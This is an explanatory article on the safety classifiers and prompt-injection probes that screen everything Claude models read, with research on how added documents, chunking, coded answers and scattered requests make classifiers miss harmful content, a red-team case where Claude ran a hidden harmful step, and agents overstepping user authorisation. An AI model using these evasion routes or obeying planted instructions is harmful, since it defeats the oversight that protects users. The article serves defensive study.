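# Safety classifiers that screen everything an AI model reads

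## What these classifiers are and why they read more than the user's message

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main AI model behind a chatbot, that scores text for a defined kind of harm, such as help with a cyberattack. If the score passes a limit, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a different model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, runs such classifiers on every request to its strongest public models. They score what the user types as well as uploaded files, notes saved from earlier conversations, messages from a linked mailbox and web search results, so a sentence somebody else wrote can cause a user to get a weaker model.

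Suppose an office manager gives Claude Opus 5.5 a folder of forty documents and types "Summarise this folder". Thirty-nine are contracts and minutes. The other is a consultant's report on a break-in to the company's servers, and it reprints some of the intruders' code. The request has nothing to do with hacking, but the report may be enough to set off the classifier for cyberattacks. If it does, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, writes the summary, and the manager sees a notice that the model has changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, "content you didn't type" can cause the switch.

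### The parts of a check

The *context* is all the text and images that the main model receives for one request. In the example, it includes the three-word instruction, the forty documents and any earlier turns of the conversation. It may also include *memory*, which is notes that the product saved in past sessions and loads again, such as a note that this user likes short summaries. A *connector* lets the model read from another service, such as a mailbox or a document store. If the office manager kept the folder in an online drive, a connector would fetch it. *Third-party content* is anything in the context that the user did not write, which here could include all forty documents.

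An *input classifier* scores what goes into the main model, before or while the model answers. In the example, an input classifier reacts to the consultant's report. An *output classifier* scores what the main model writes. It might let the folder through but stop the answer halfway if the summary began to reproduce working attack code.

The developer chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. A *flag* is the verdict that a text has scored above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 (an invented figure), the system would flag a report that scored 0.83 but not one that scored 0.75.

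A *false positive* is a flag on content that the developer's policy allows. A flag on the office manager's folder is one, assuming the policy lets people summarise incident reports. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* lists git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code, among the possible triggers for a set of classifiers that screen for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Encoded text like this can resemble an attempt to hide something. A *false negative* is a failure to flag content that the policy prohibits, such as a request for ransomware help that the classifier scores as ordinary programming because of its wording.

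According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the classifiers are Claude models given either written instructions or extra training for the job. Anthropic can run several at once on the same conversation, each to detect a different harm.

### What "always-on" means

Anthropic runs these checks on every user request, not just on a sample or on accounts that look suspicious. The classifiers screen a toxicology student's messages as well as a would-be poisoner's. Anthropic puts the volume at trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and it has to limit both the computing cost and the number of harmless requests that the classifiers stop.

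Claude also declines some requests without any classifier. For example, Anthropic trains the main model to refuse help with malicious code or fraud. The model writes these refusals itself, so it can explain why or help with the harmless part of the request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Opus 5.5 might well have summarised the consultant's report without a classifier, but once a classifier raises a flag, the model no longer decides whether to respond.

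Review after the fact is a third layer. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards described fast classifiers that act in real time and more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the safeguards). Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for each account, because some abuse, such as an automated influence campaign, looks harmful only in aggregate. Offline review can lead to a warning or a closed account, but it comes too late to stop the model's answer. Anthropic counts classifiers as one of several safeguards, along with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

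### Two reasons to score the whole context, and two kinds of detector

If a classifier scored only the typed message, a user could put a harmful question in an attached file and type "answer the question in the file". The main model works from the whole context, so checking anything less leaves a gap that takes no skill to find. Text outside the user's message can also trigger a classifier by accident in harmless software. For example, one of Anthropic's classifiers reacts to requests that the model write out its internal reasoning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers who trigger it by accident that the offending words may be in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or in a tool description. People using the finished app usually won't have seen either one.

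The other reason is *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants an instruction in a web page, email or document in the hope that an AI model will read it and obey. Checking the connector does not remove this risk, because the content that comes through it can still be malicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every malware check and still load a project's description file with a planted instruction inside.

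These two dangers call for different detectors because they depend on different people's intentions. A *misuse classifier* looks for signs that the user wants help with something harmful. A *prompt-injection detector* looks for signs that someone wrote third-party content to take control of the model, in which case the user is usually the victim.

A misuse classifier and an injection detector can give different results on the files in the folder. The consultant's report contains attack code, so a misuse classifier may flag it, but an injection detector should pass it because the consultant wasn't trying to command an AI model. If one of the contracts has a line telling any AI assistant to forward the user's mail to an outside address, an injection detector should flag that line. A misuse classifier for weapons or cyberattacks may find nothing, since forwarding mail is an everyday task. The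 sensible responses also differ. Keeping the planted line from reaching or affecting the model helps, while moving the office manager to a weaker model does nothing about it.

Anthropic does some of this screening in its agent products, which act on the user's computer as well as answer questions. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls pass through software that can inspect the results before they enter the model's context, and Anthropic notes that a small, fast model is good enough for this. The engineers prefer to check live, even though it slows the product down, because a later reviewer would miss the attack. If a planted instruction leads the model to send data out, the log shows only a successful call that the user had authorised. Memory increases the risk because an instruction that gets into saved notes loads again in every new session.

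The division between the two detectors depends on knowing who wrote each piece of text, which isn't always possible. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt with a harmful step hidden among routine ones. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the attacker's instruction arrived in the user's own message, the engineers concluded that a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. They relied instead on limiting what the model could access.

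When a user's conversation moves to another model, Anthropic's documents suggest that a misuse classifier caused the switch. The developer documentation lists five categories of classifier refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy. The list does not include prompt injection. The categories for competing models and reasoning extraction protect Anthropic's own technology at least as much as they protect the public, so the term "safety classifier" does not quite fit the whole set.

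### From single messages to broad coverage

Automated moderation on websites and in early chatbots mostly screened one comment, picture or message at a time for things like threats or sexual content. Anthropic still runs one check of this kind, which compares uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic introduced classifiers for weapons topics to Claude with Opus 4 in May 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them but could not rule it out, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 went without the stricter safety tier. The later Sonnet 4.5 had classifiers on both inputs and outputs, but only for what Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* calls "a narrow category of harmful content". Anthropic was worried about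 long, end-to-end work on a weapon of mass destruction, which it expected to take a serious attacker dozens of queries over weeks or months. It did not intend to block general scientific discussion.

Classifiers that block cyber requests came later, and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the blocking the company has since added to its Opus and Sonnet models, including a ban on activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

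Anthropic greatly widened the range of requests its classifiers covered with Fable 5 in June 2026. It thought its narrow selection of bioweapons queries might no longer be enough, because well-funded groups might seek help with risky biological research and models had become much better at real scientific work. As evidence of that improvement, it cited a gene therapy task, predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models at this task without being trained for it. Much of this knowledge is *dual use*, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic chose to redirect most biology and chemistry requests, along with a wide range of offensive cyber tasks, to a weaker model. It said it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner.

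In the company's early count, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes the many people who never ask about biology or security, so it gives little idea of how often the classifiers would have fired for a virologist. Understanding AI wrote in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

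Anthropic has been narrowing the classifiers since. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, saying that many fewer benign requests would trigger it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company claimed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions with Fable 5.1, released in September, and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. These are all Anthropic's own figures, and they count interventions rather than mistakes. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before, but fewer blocks don't show that, because a classifier that missed more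 attacks would also block less.

As of November 2026 the coverage differs from model to model:

| Model | What its classifiers cover |
| --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity; much dual-use biology; attempts to copy the model's abilities or extract its reasoning; a few tasks in building large language models |
| Fable 5.2 | High-risk cybersecurity tasks; most biology research tasks |
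| Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity; dual-use biology; a few tasks in building large language models; extraction of the model's reasoning |
| Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity; extraction of the model's reasoning; in biology, safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Classifiers that can decline a request |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

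Claude Mythos 5.2 is deliberately left out of the table. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use it. Anthropic can offer the model to everyone else because Fable has cyber and biology safeguards.

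## How files, memory, connectors and web pages reach the classifier

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes checks that cover "everything the model reads", including text outside the newest message: saved memory, uploaded files, pages from a web search and anything a connector brings in. Anthropic gives the same list on its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It warns on both pages that any of this text can cause a block or a switch to another model.

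The list is probably incomplete, since "everything" should also include the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the earlier turns of the conversation. Neither page specifies which classifiers screen which sources of text, so a user can't learn from them whether, for example, the cyberattack check treats a saved memory the same way as an uploaded file.

### One email summary, step by step

Suppose a hospital pharmacy employee uses Opus 5.5 with a connector to her mailbox and web search turned on. She types "Summarise this week's email".

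Before the user sends a request, the app has already assembled some text. This includes the developer's system prompt, tool descriptions written by the companies behind the connector and the search tool, and a note from memory that the user likes bullet points. A classifier can therefore score this text as soon as the session opens. Anthropic expects classifiers at session start-up to become more common because the share of an agent's context that survives from one session to the next keeps growing.

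Her four words enter the context next. They are the only part she writes herself, and an input classifier can score them before the model produces any output. A check that stopped here would find nothing wrong.

The model then writes a tool call, a short structured request to the connector for all messages since Monday. An output classifier could score the call, but it contains little except a date.

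The connector returns thirty emails. Most are from colleagues, and a few are from a supplier and a newsletter. In one, a doctor in the emergency department has sent a toxicology paper about how a pesticide poisons people, written by researchers the employee has never met. A classifier can first score the paper after the connector returns it and before the model takes its next step.

The model finds an unfamiliar compound in the paper and searches the web for it, which adds passages from several pages to the context. Strangers wrote these passages and a search engine picked them. The employee didn't ask for the search and may not notice that it happened. A classifier can score the passages when they arrive.

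Finally, the model writes the summary, and an output classifier can score it as the words appear. Anthropic distinguishes requests it blocks before Claude responds from those it blocks partway through the response, so the checks evidently run at both points.

Toxicology is one of the dual-use areas that can move a conversation from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. If the employee had started on Opus 5, the paper's biology content would not have caused a switch, because Anthropic doesn't make that model fall back on biology, chemistry or life-sciences questions. On Fable 5, the risk of a switch would be about the same as on Opus 5.5, since their biology classifiers are similar. Anthropic still wants Opus 5.5 to handle everyday health questions, such as explaining lab results. A paper on pesticide poisoning falls somewhere between everyday health and dual-use toxicology, so she would have to try it to see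 whether it causes a switch.

### Why old text comes back on every turn

Suppose the summary arrives without trouble, and the employee then asks which emails need a reply by Friday. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the app sends the conversation again, including the emails, the paper and the web pages. The classifiers therefore check the paper again. For the same reason, Anthropic warns that a conversation may fall back again while the original request is still part of it.

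The same thing happens within a single task, because every tool result leads to a new call. The example took four model calls, one each to request the mail, request the search, write the summary and answer the follow-up. The toxicology paper was in the context for three of them.

Screening the same text repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' actions before they run, in sessions whose context often reaches about 100,000 tokens. If an agent reaches that length in twenty steps of 5,000 tokens each, a classifier that rescores the whole context at every step processes 1.05 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for one that scores each new piece once.

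To reduce cost, *AgentTrust* can send its judge, a language model, only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict when less than a fifth of the context has changed and all the changes are at the end. This works well if whether the old text is harmful doesn't depend on the new text, and vice versa. But if an early email contains half of something dangerous and a later web page contains the other half, the judge has to recognise the combination from a summary written before the second half arrived. Caching is safer in this respect because the judge can still take account of the full text. The provider lowers the price by storing its computations for the unchanged beginning of the context.

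### Scoring the whole context or pieces of it

A classifier can score the thirty emails, the paper and the web pages as one long text, or software can split them into pieces for the classifier to score separately. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*.

Researchers generated 94 passages of hate speech with an uncensored language model and asked nine AI models to translate them. An input classifier screened each request before it reached the model. The researchers tested four classifiers: three versions of Llama Guard (a family of open classifiers from Meta) and OpenAI's Moderation API. Each classifier received the passages on their own, then mixed into longer stretches of harmless news text, and then as mixed text split into pieces of at most 300 words. People judged the responses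 by hand. A translation of hate speech counted as harmful, which is a debatable policy.

With GPT-5.2 as the translator, these were the numbers of harmful responses that got through, out of 94 (converted here from the published rates):

| Input classifier | Passage alone | Mixed text, screened whole | Mixed text, screened in pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 5 | 84 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 90 | 16 |
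| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 71 | 3 |
| Moderation API | 0 | 5 | 1 |

These counts include a passage only if the classifier missed it and the model then translated it, so they depend heavily on the model. When Llama Guard 2 screened the mixed text whole, Llama 2 produced 8 harmful responses and Qwen3 produced 92. The classifier had the same inputs in both cases, so it must have missed at least 92 of the 94 passages, and Llama 2 refused most of what the classifier let through.

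The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the Moderation API, which did far better than the others. Chu and colleagues had used it to decide which of their generated passages were harmful enough to keep, so it had flagged all 94 before the experiment began. Its zero in the first column therefore means very little. Its score of 5 on the mixed text is more informative, although passages it had already flagged may have been easier for it to detect than a fresh sample.

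Piecewise screening helped with all four classifiers in this example. However, every input contained hate speech, so the experiment did not measure the false positive rate, which should rise when inputs are screened in pieces. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in a thousand and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in a folder of 100 harmless pieces is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Real errors are not independent, since a folder of toxicology papers will contain many pieces that look alarming for the same reason, but scoring more pieces still creates more chances for error.

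Screening each item separately would probably be worse for the pharmacy employee. When the classifier scores the whole context, thirty emails about rotas and deliveries dilute the paper's effect on the score. If it scores the paper alone, it has only a text on how a poison works, without the doctor's covering note, which might explain that the paper is for Thursday's teaching session.

*SkillGate* (2026) describes a compromise for screening the instruction files that coding agents load. A lightweight filter marks suspicious spots in a file. The software cuts out each spot with 500 characters on either side and sends up to 20 of these excerpts to a language model, along with a preamble that identifies the file. Lowering the limit from 20 excerpts to 5 reduced token use and slightly reduced accuracy. The filter is the weak point, because the language model never receives any part of a file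 in which the filter marked nothing.

### How harmless documents change a verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that adding even one document can change a verdict, so the much greater length of the mixed text in Chu and colleagues' experiment may not fully explain the misses. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The pharmacy employee's web search does roughly this.

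The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing test sets and retrieved five related passages from English Wikipedia for each query. Five classifiers then judged each query twice, once alone and once with the passages attached. Three of the classifiers were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models with open weights that the researchers had instructed to act as classifiers. A reliable classifier should give the same verdict both times, because an encyclopaedia article doesn't change what the user is asking for.

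Adding the passages changed the verdict for 10.9% of the queries on average. In 72% of those cases, the classifier was right about the query alone but wrong with the passages added, so it let through something it would otherwise have caught. The share of queries with changed verdicts ranged from 3% to 24% across classifiers. Llama Guard 4, the newest of its family in the test, was the least stable, and about nine in ten of its changes were for the worse.

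She and her colleagues also tested the five as output classifiers, which judge a query together with the model's response. Adding the Wikipedia passages changed 8.4% of these verdicts. The responses had no correct labels to compare against, so they checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

By contrast, the Wikipedia text improved more verdicts on harmless queries than it worsened. The researchers used 1,569 innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, taken from two test sets that measure excessive caution. About 14% of the input verdicts changed, and a third of those changes were for the worse. In most of the other cases, a classifier that had wrongly flagged a question now let it pass. The Wikipedia text seems to push classifiers towards a verdict of "safe" whatever the user has asked. She et al. suggest that the classifiers may associate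 informative prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

Most of this effect came from the first document, and going from one to ten added few further changes, which suggests that length isn't the main cause. Replacing the related documents with random articles made some input classifiers steadier and Llama Guard 4 less steady, so relevance doesn't fully explain the effect either.

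For the pharmacy employee, a week of dull email might therefore reduce the chance of a flag, though it would also help hide something dangerous. This is an extrapolation, because She et al. added only harmless documents to their queries, and Chu et al. compared the input classifiers on hate speech alone, although their wider dataset covered ten categories of harmful content. Neither group tested Anthropic's classifiers or a harmless request with an alarming but legitimate document.

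### Keeping or dropping labels of origin

Software can label each piece of text with its source, for example by marking the toxicology paper as an attachment from another person. The classifier could then apply a strict rule to the employee's own words and a more lenient one to the paper. But a lenient rule for files would let more harmful text through, which screening the whole context is meant to prevent. Developers can use the label as evidence, but not as proof that the text is harmless.

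It is also unclear how well classifiers use such information. She and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their five classifiers to mention that the input might contain retrieved documents, and told them to judge only the query or the response. This reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five input classifiers and all five output classifiers. But for four of the five input classifiers, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Giving the larger OpenAI model more time to reason helped by only about half a percentage point on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases.

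Anthropic removes all third-party text from the input to one of its other classifiers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that lets the coding agent work without asking the user to approve each step, while a classifier approves or blocks its riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own prose. The results could include a hostile web page that tries to manipulate the classifier, and the agent's prose could persuade it to make a bad decision.

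Anthropic also tested adding Claude's prose and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose has a drawback too. If Claude tries to cancel a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked it up or invented it.

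A misuse classifier can't solve the problem in this way, because files and web pages are part of what it has to screen.

Labels can also be wrong about where text came from. Claude Code sometimes gives part of a job to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own context. The main agent's instruction appears there as if it were the user's message, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its action classifier at the handover, while it is still clear that the agent chose the task, and again when the results come back. Anthropic warns that a system might trust a subagent's report more than a raw web page, even though a malicious page may have shaped the report. Similarly, a note that the software saved to memory from somebody's email last month may look like something the user said when it loads again.

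### Long documents, images and scans

A main model can often take in more text than a small classifier. She et al. had to leave Llama Guard 2 out of their tests with eight or more documents because most of the inputs were too long for it. A developer can cut the classifier's input short, but this leaves the end of a long report unscreened. Splitting the report brings back the problems of screening text in pieces, and a classifier with a larger capacity adds cost to every request.

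If the toxicology paper is a scan, the file contains images of pages, and a text-only classifier can't score them until other software transcribes them. That software makes mistakes, particularly with tables and handwriting, and may leave out a diagram entirely. A classifier that accepts images doesn't need a transcription but uses more computing power. The choice between the two classifiers matters most when the main model can read images, because it may understand a page that the text-only classifier never received.

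Anthropic does not say on its help pages for Fable and Opus whether the classifiers score the context whole or in pieces, whether they receive labels showing where text came from, or how they handle long documents, images and scans. The pharmacy employee can learn from these pages that an email attachment might have caused her switch to Opus 5, but not whether one paragraph of the paper or the week's email as a whole triggered the classifier, or whether the classifier took into account that someone else had sent the paper.

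### A probe for planted instructions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans the results of tool calls for prompt injection before they enter the context. Anthropic calls the detector a probe and says it covers files the agent reads, web pages it fetches, command output and responses from external tools.

If some text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning that Claude should treat the content with suspicion and follow the user's actual request. The suspicious text still enters the context, so a false positive does the user little harm. For example, a web page about prompt injection might trigger a warning, but Claude can still summarise it. The drawback is that the defence depends on Claude heeding the warning.

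The classifier for risky actions provides a second line of defence. It never receives tool results, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. An attacker would have to get past the probe and then steer Claude into an action that the second classifier judges to be both safe and what the user wanted. In this post, Anthropic reports error rates for the action classifier but not for the probe, so the post doesn't show how often planted instructions get past the first check.

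Anthropic points out that a remote tool's behaviour can change at any time. The tool therefore needs this kind of scanning even after the user has approved it.

### Which text other providers screen

Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* explains how developers can build their own filter by giving a Gemini model a set of instructions. It recommends Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, for its low cost and speed. The guide doesn't cover which checks Google runs on its own products. Slack, the workplace messaging company, applies content filters to its built-in AI features and lets administrators choose from three settings.

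| Check | Text it covers | What it looks for | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Everything the model reads, including memory, connector content, web search results and files | Misuse in areas such as cyberattacks, plus attempts to extract the model's reasoning; the areas vary by model | Anthropic, on every user request |
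| Anthropic's probe in Claude Code | Files, web pages, command output and responses from external tools | Planted instructions | Runs as part of auto mode, which users can choose |
| Google Cloud's Gemini filter | User inputs, tool inputs, and model or agent outputs | Whatever the developer specifies; the sample instructions mention jailbreaks, off-topic conversations and offensive content | The developer who builds it |
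| Slack's content filters | User-generated inputs to Slackbot (its AI assistant), search and workflow creation | By default, prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity | Slack, with settings for administrators |

The strictest Slack setting also aims to block profiling of employees, such as questions about their performance. The loosest setting turns off the content filters but keeps Slack's other protections, including those against prompt injection.

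Slack's phrase "user-generated inputs" is harder to interpret than Anthropic's list. When an employee asks Slackbot to summarise a channel, her question is clearly a user-generated input. Other users wrote the messages in the channel, and it is unclear from the phrase whether the filters score them.

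## How the classifier reaches a verdict and where its line is drawn

Anthropic's researchers have published two papers on how a classifier reaches a verdict, which the company's help pages don't explain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. Language models turn the rules into training examples for the classifier.

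### From written rules to training examples

The published constitution covers chemical weapons. The blocked topics include acquiring, producing and weaponising chemicals on the strictest international control list, and evading suppliers' checks on orders. The list of harmless topics is much longer and includes common medicines, soap production and laboratory safety. It even includes some crimes, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

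Other entries reuse words from the blocked list in innocent settings, such as purifying natural gas or developing a release system for a computer program. These are *hard negatives*, harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones. They presumably make the classifier less likely to flag a text because of a single word such as "purification".

To produce the examples, a language model without safety training writes requests that cover each rule, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them, changing the system prompt or wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a further model generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. They then train an existing language model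 on the labelled collection.

This method lets Anthropic respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for people to collect them. However, the classifier's accuracy depends on which situations the examples cover. The published list of variations doesn't include the pharmacy employee's situation, an innocent request with an alarming document attached. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security, so their training data may include such cases.

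### The score and the threshold

The classifier gives each text *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text if *s(x)* exceeds the threshold *t*. The input classifier in the 2025 system scores the whole input at once. The output classifier updates its score after every token, each time estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

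A late flag can be useless because the user has already seen everything before it. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs from attempted jailbreaks and found that in 1.17% of attempts, harmful information had appeared before the output classifier raised a flag. In their first public test, a bug in the surrounding software also let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose that *s* is the true probability that a request is harmful. Let *M* be the cost of a miss (letting a harmful request through) and *F* the cost of a false positive. Allowing the request then has an expected cost of *s* × *M*, while blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *s*) × *F*. Blocking is cheaper when

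*s* > *F* / (*F* + *M*),

so the right-hand side is the best value for *t*.

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false positive, the threshold is 0.01, and the system should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. This is why a developer who is worried about biological weapons may knowingly block many students and doctors. A milder response than refusal also lowers the threshold. If wrongly sending a user to a weaker model does half as much harm as wrongly refusing, the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 0.005.

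The formula works only if the score is an accurate probability. A classifier trained on data full of attacks may overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. It is also hard to quantify the harm of a chemical attack, or of wasting a chemist's afternoon.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives first, so they didn't have to state how bad a missed jailbreak is compared with a false positive, though the limits imply an answer. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives in conversations with several turns, and the rate for single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that tend to trigger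 refusals, they could add at most 5 percentage points.

Refusal rates varied widely with these choices. An early prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. An improved version with the narrower chemical weapons constitution raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, a net difference of about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, so the range of topics matters as well as the classifier's quality.

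The chemical weapons version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, but required 23.7% more compute. In the sample used to estimate that increase, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so about 97% of the text the classifiers had to process was input. Typed questions are usually short, so files and earlier conversation turns can easily make up most of an input this long.

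### Judging the answer together with the input

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, mostly innocent text, and the input classifier might not recognize the parts as one request. An attacker could also get the model to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to an output classifier that wasn't given the question.

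The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It first scores the input alone, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, taking the input into account. They didn't need a special training method because their existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

Paid outside testers searched each design for jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

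That is about half the old rate, but with only two weaknesses found, the difference could be luck. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four weaknesses, with roughly a one in five chance of two or fewer. The argument for the design is more convincing than this comparison, since a coded answer is much easier to recognise next to the question that set up the code.

An exchange classifier could also help people whose files are alarming but legitimate. In principle, it can distinguish a harmless summary of a toxicology paper from an answer that extracts instructions for poisoning someone. But it scores the input before there is any answer, so the paper alone could trigger a flag.

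### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the answers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less computing power in front of it. This first classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing power but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the developer can set a low threshold there.

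If the first check costs *c₁* per request, the second costs *c₂*, and the first escalates a share *e* of requests, the average cost is

*C* = *c₁* + *e* × *c₂*.

In one two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per request as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second check uses one unit of compute per request, screening 1,000 requests takes 333 units for the first stage and 100 for the second. The total is 433 units, compared with 1,000 for running the second check on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the 433 units, so reducing its compute by a given percentage would save more than reducing escalations by the same percentage.

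Cunningham and colleagues found that adding a screening step and using a more efficient model at the second stage reduced compute 5.4-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from the more efficient model.

However, the second stage can't catch harmful requests that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second flags 95% of those (invented figures), the system catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold so that the first-stage classifier would flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

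*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of screening in tiers to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negative cases. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first tier checks whether the content is about a sensitive topic such as biology, whereas theirs looks for jailbreak attempts. A topic check would escalate almost any toxicology paper, so the second tier would have to clear more innocent readers.

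### Probes that use the main model's own computations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers *activations*, and the model normally discards them after use. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

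Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already done most of it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

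A simple probe makes too many mistakes on individual words, so the researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word couldn't get a whole exchange flagged. They also gave more weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest. Without this weighting, training on harmful exchanges that begin innocently would push the probe to give innocent beginnings high scores. The weighting also heavily penalises high scores in harmless exchanges, because a single flag stops everything that follows.

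The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to obtain weapons information. When it used all the model's layers, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than that classifier did. The researchers had set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so classifiers with the same refusal rate for the general public can still have very different rates for scientists.

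A probe should also work on documents too long for a small classifier to screen, because it works on whatever the main model processes. The researchers didn't test this in the published comparison, since they cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. The agent sessions in *AgentTrust* were often about five times that length.

In the final design, the probe replaces the cheap classifier at the first stage. If it escalates an exchange, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores (before conversion to a number between 0 and 1):

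*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

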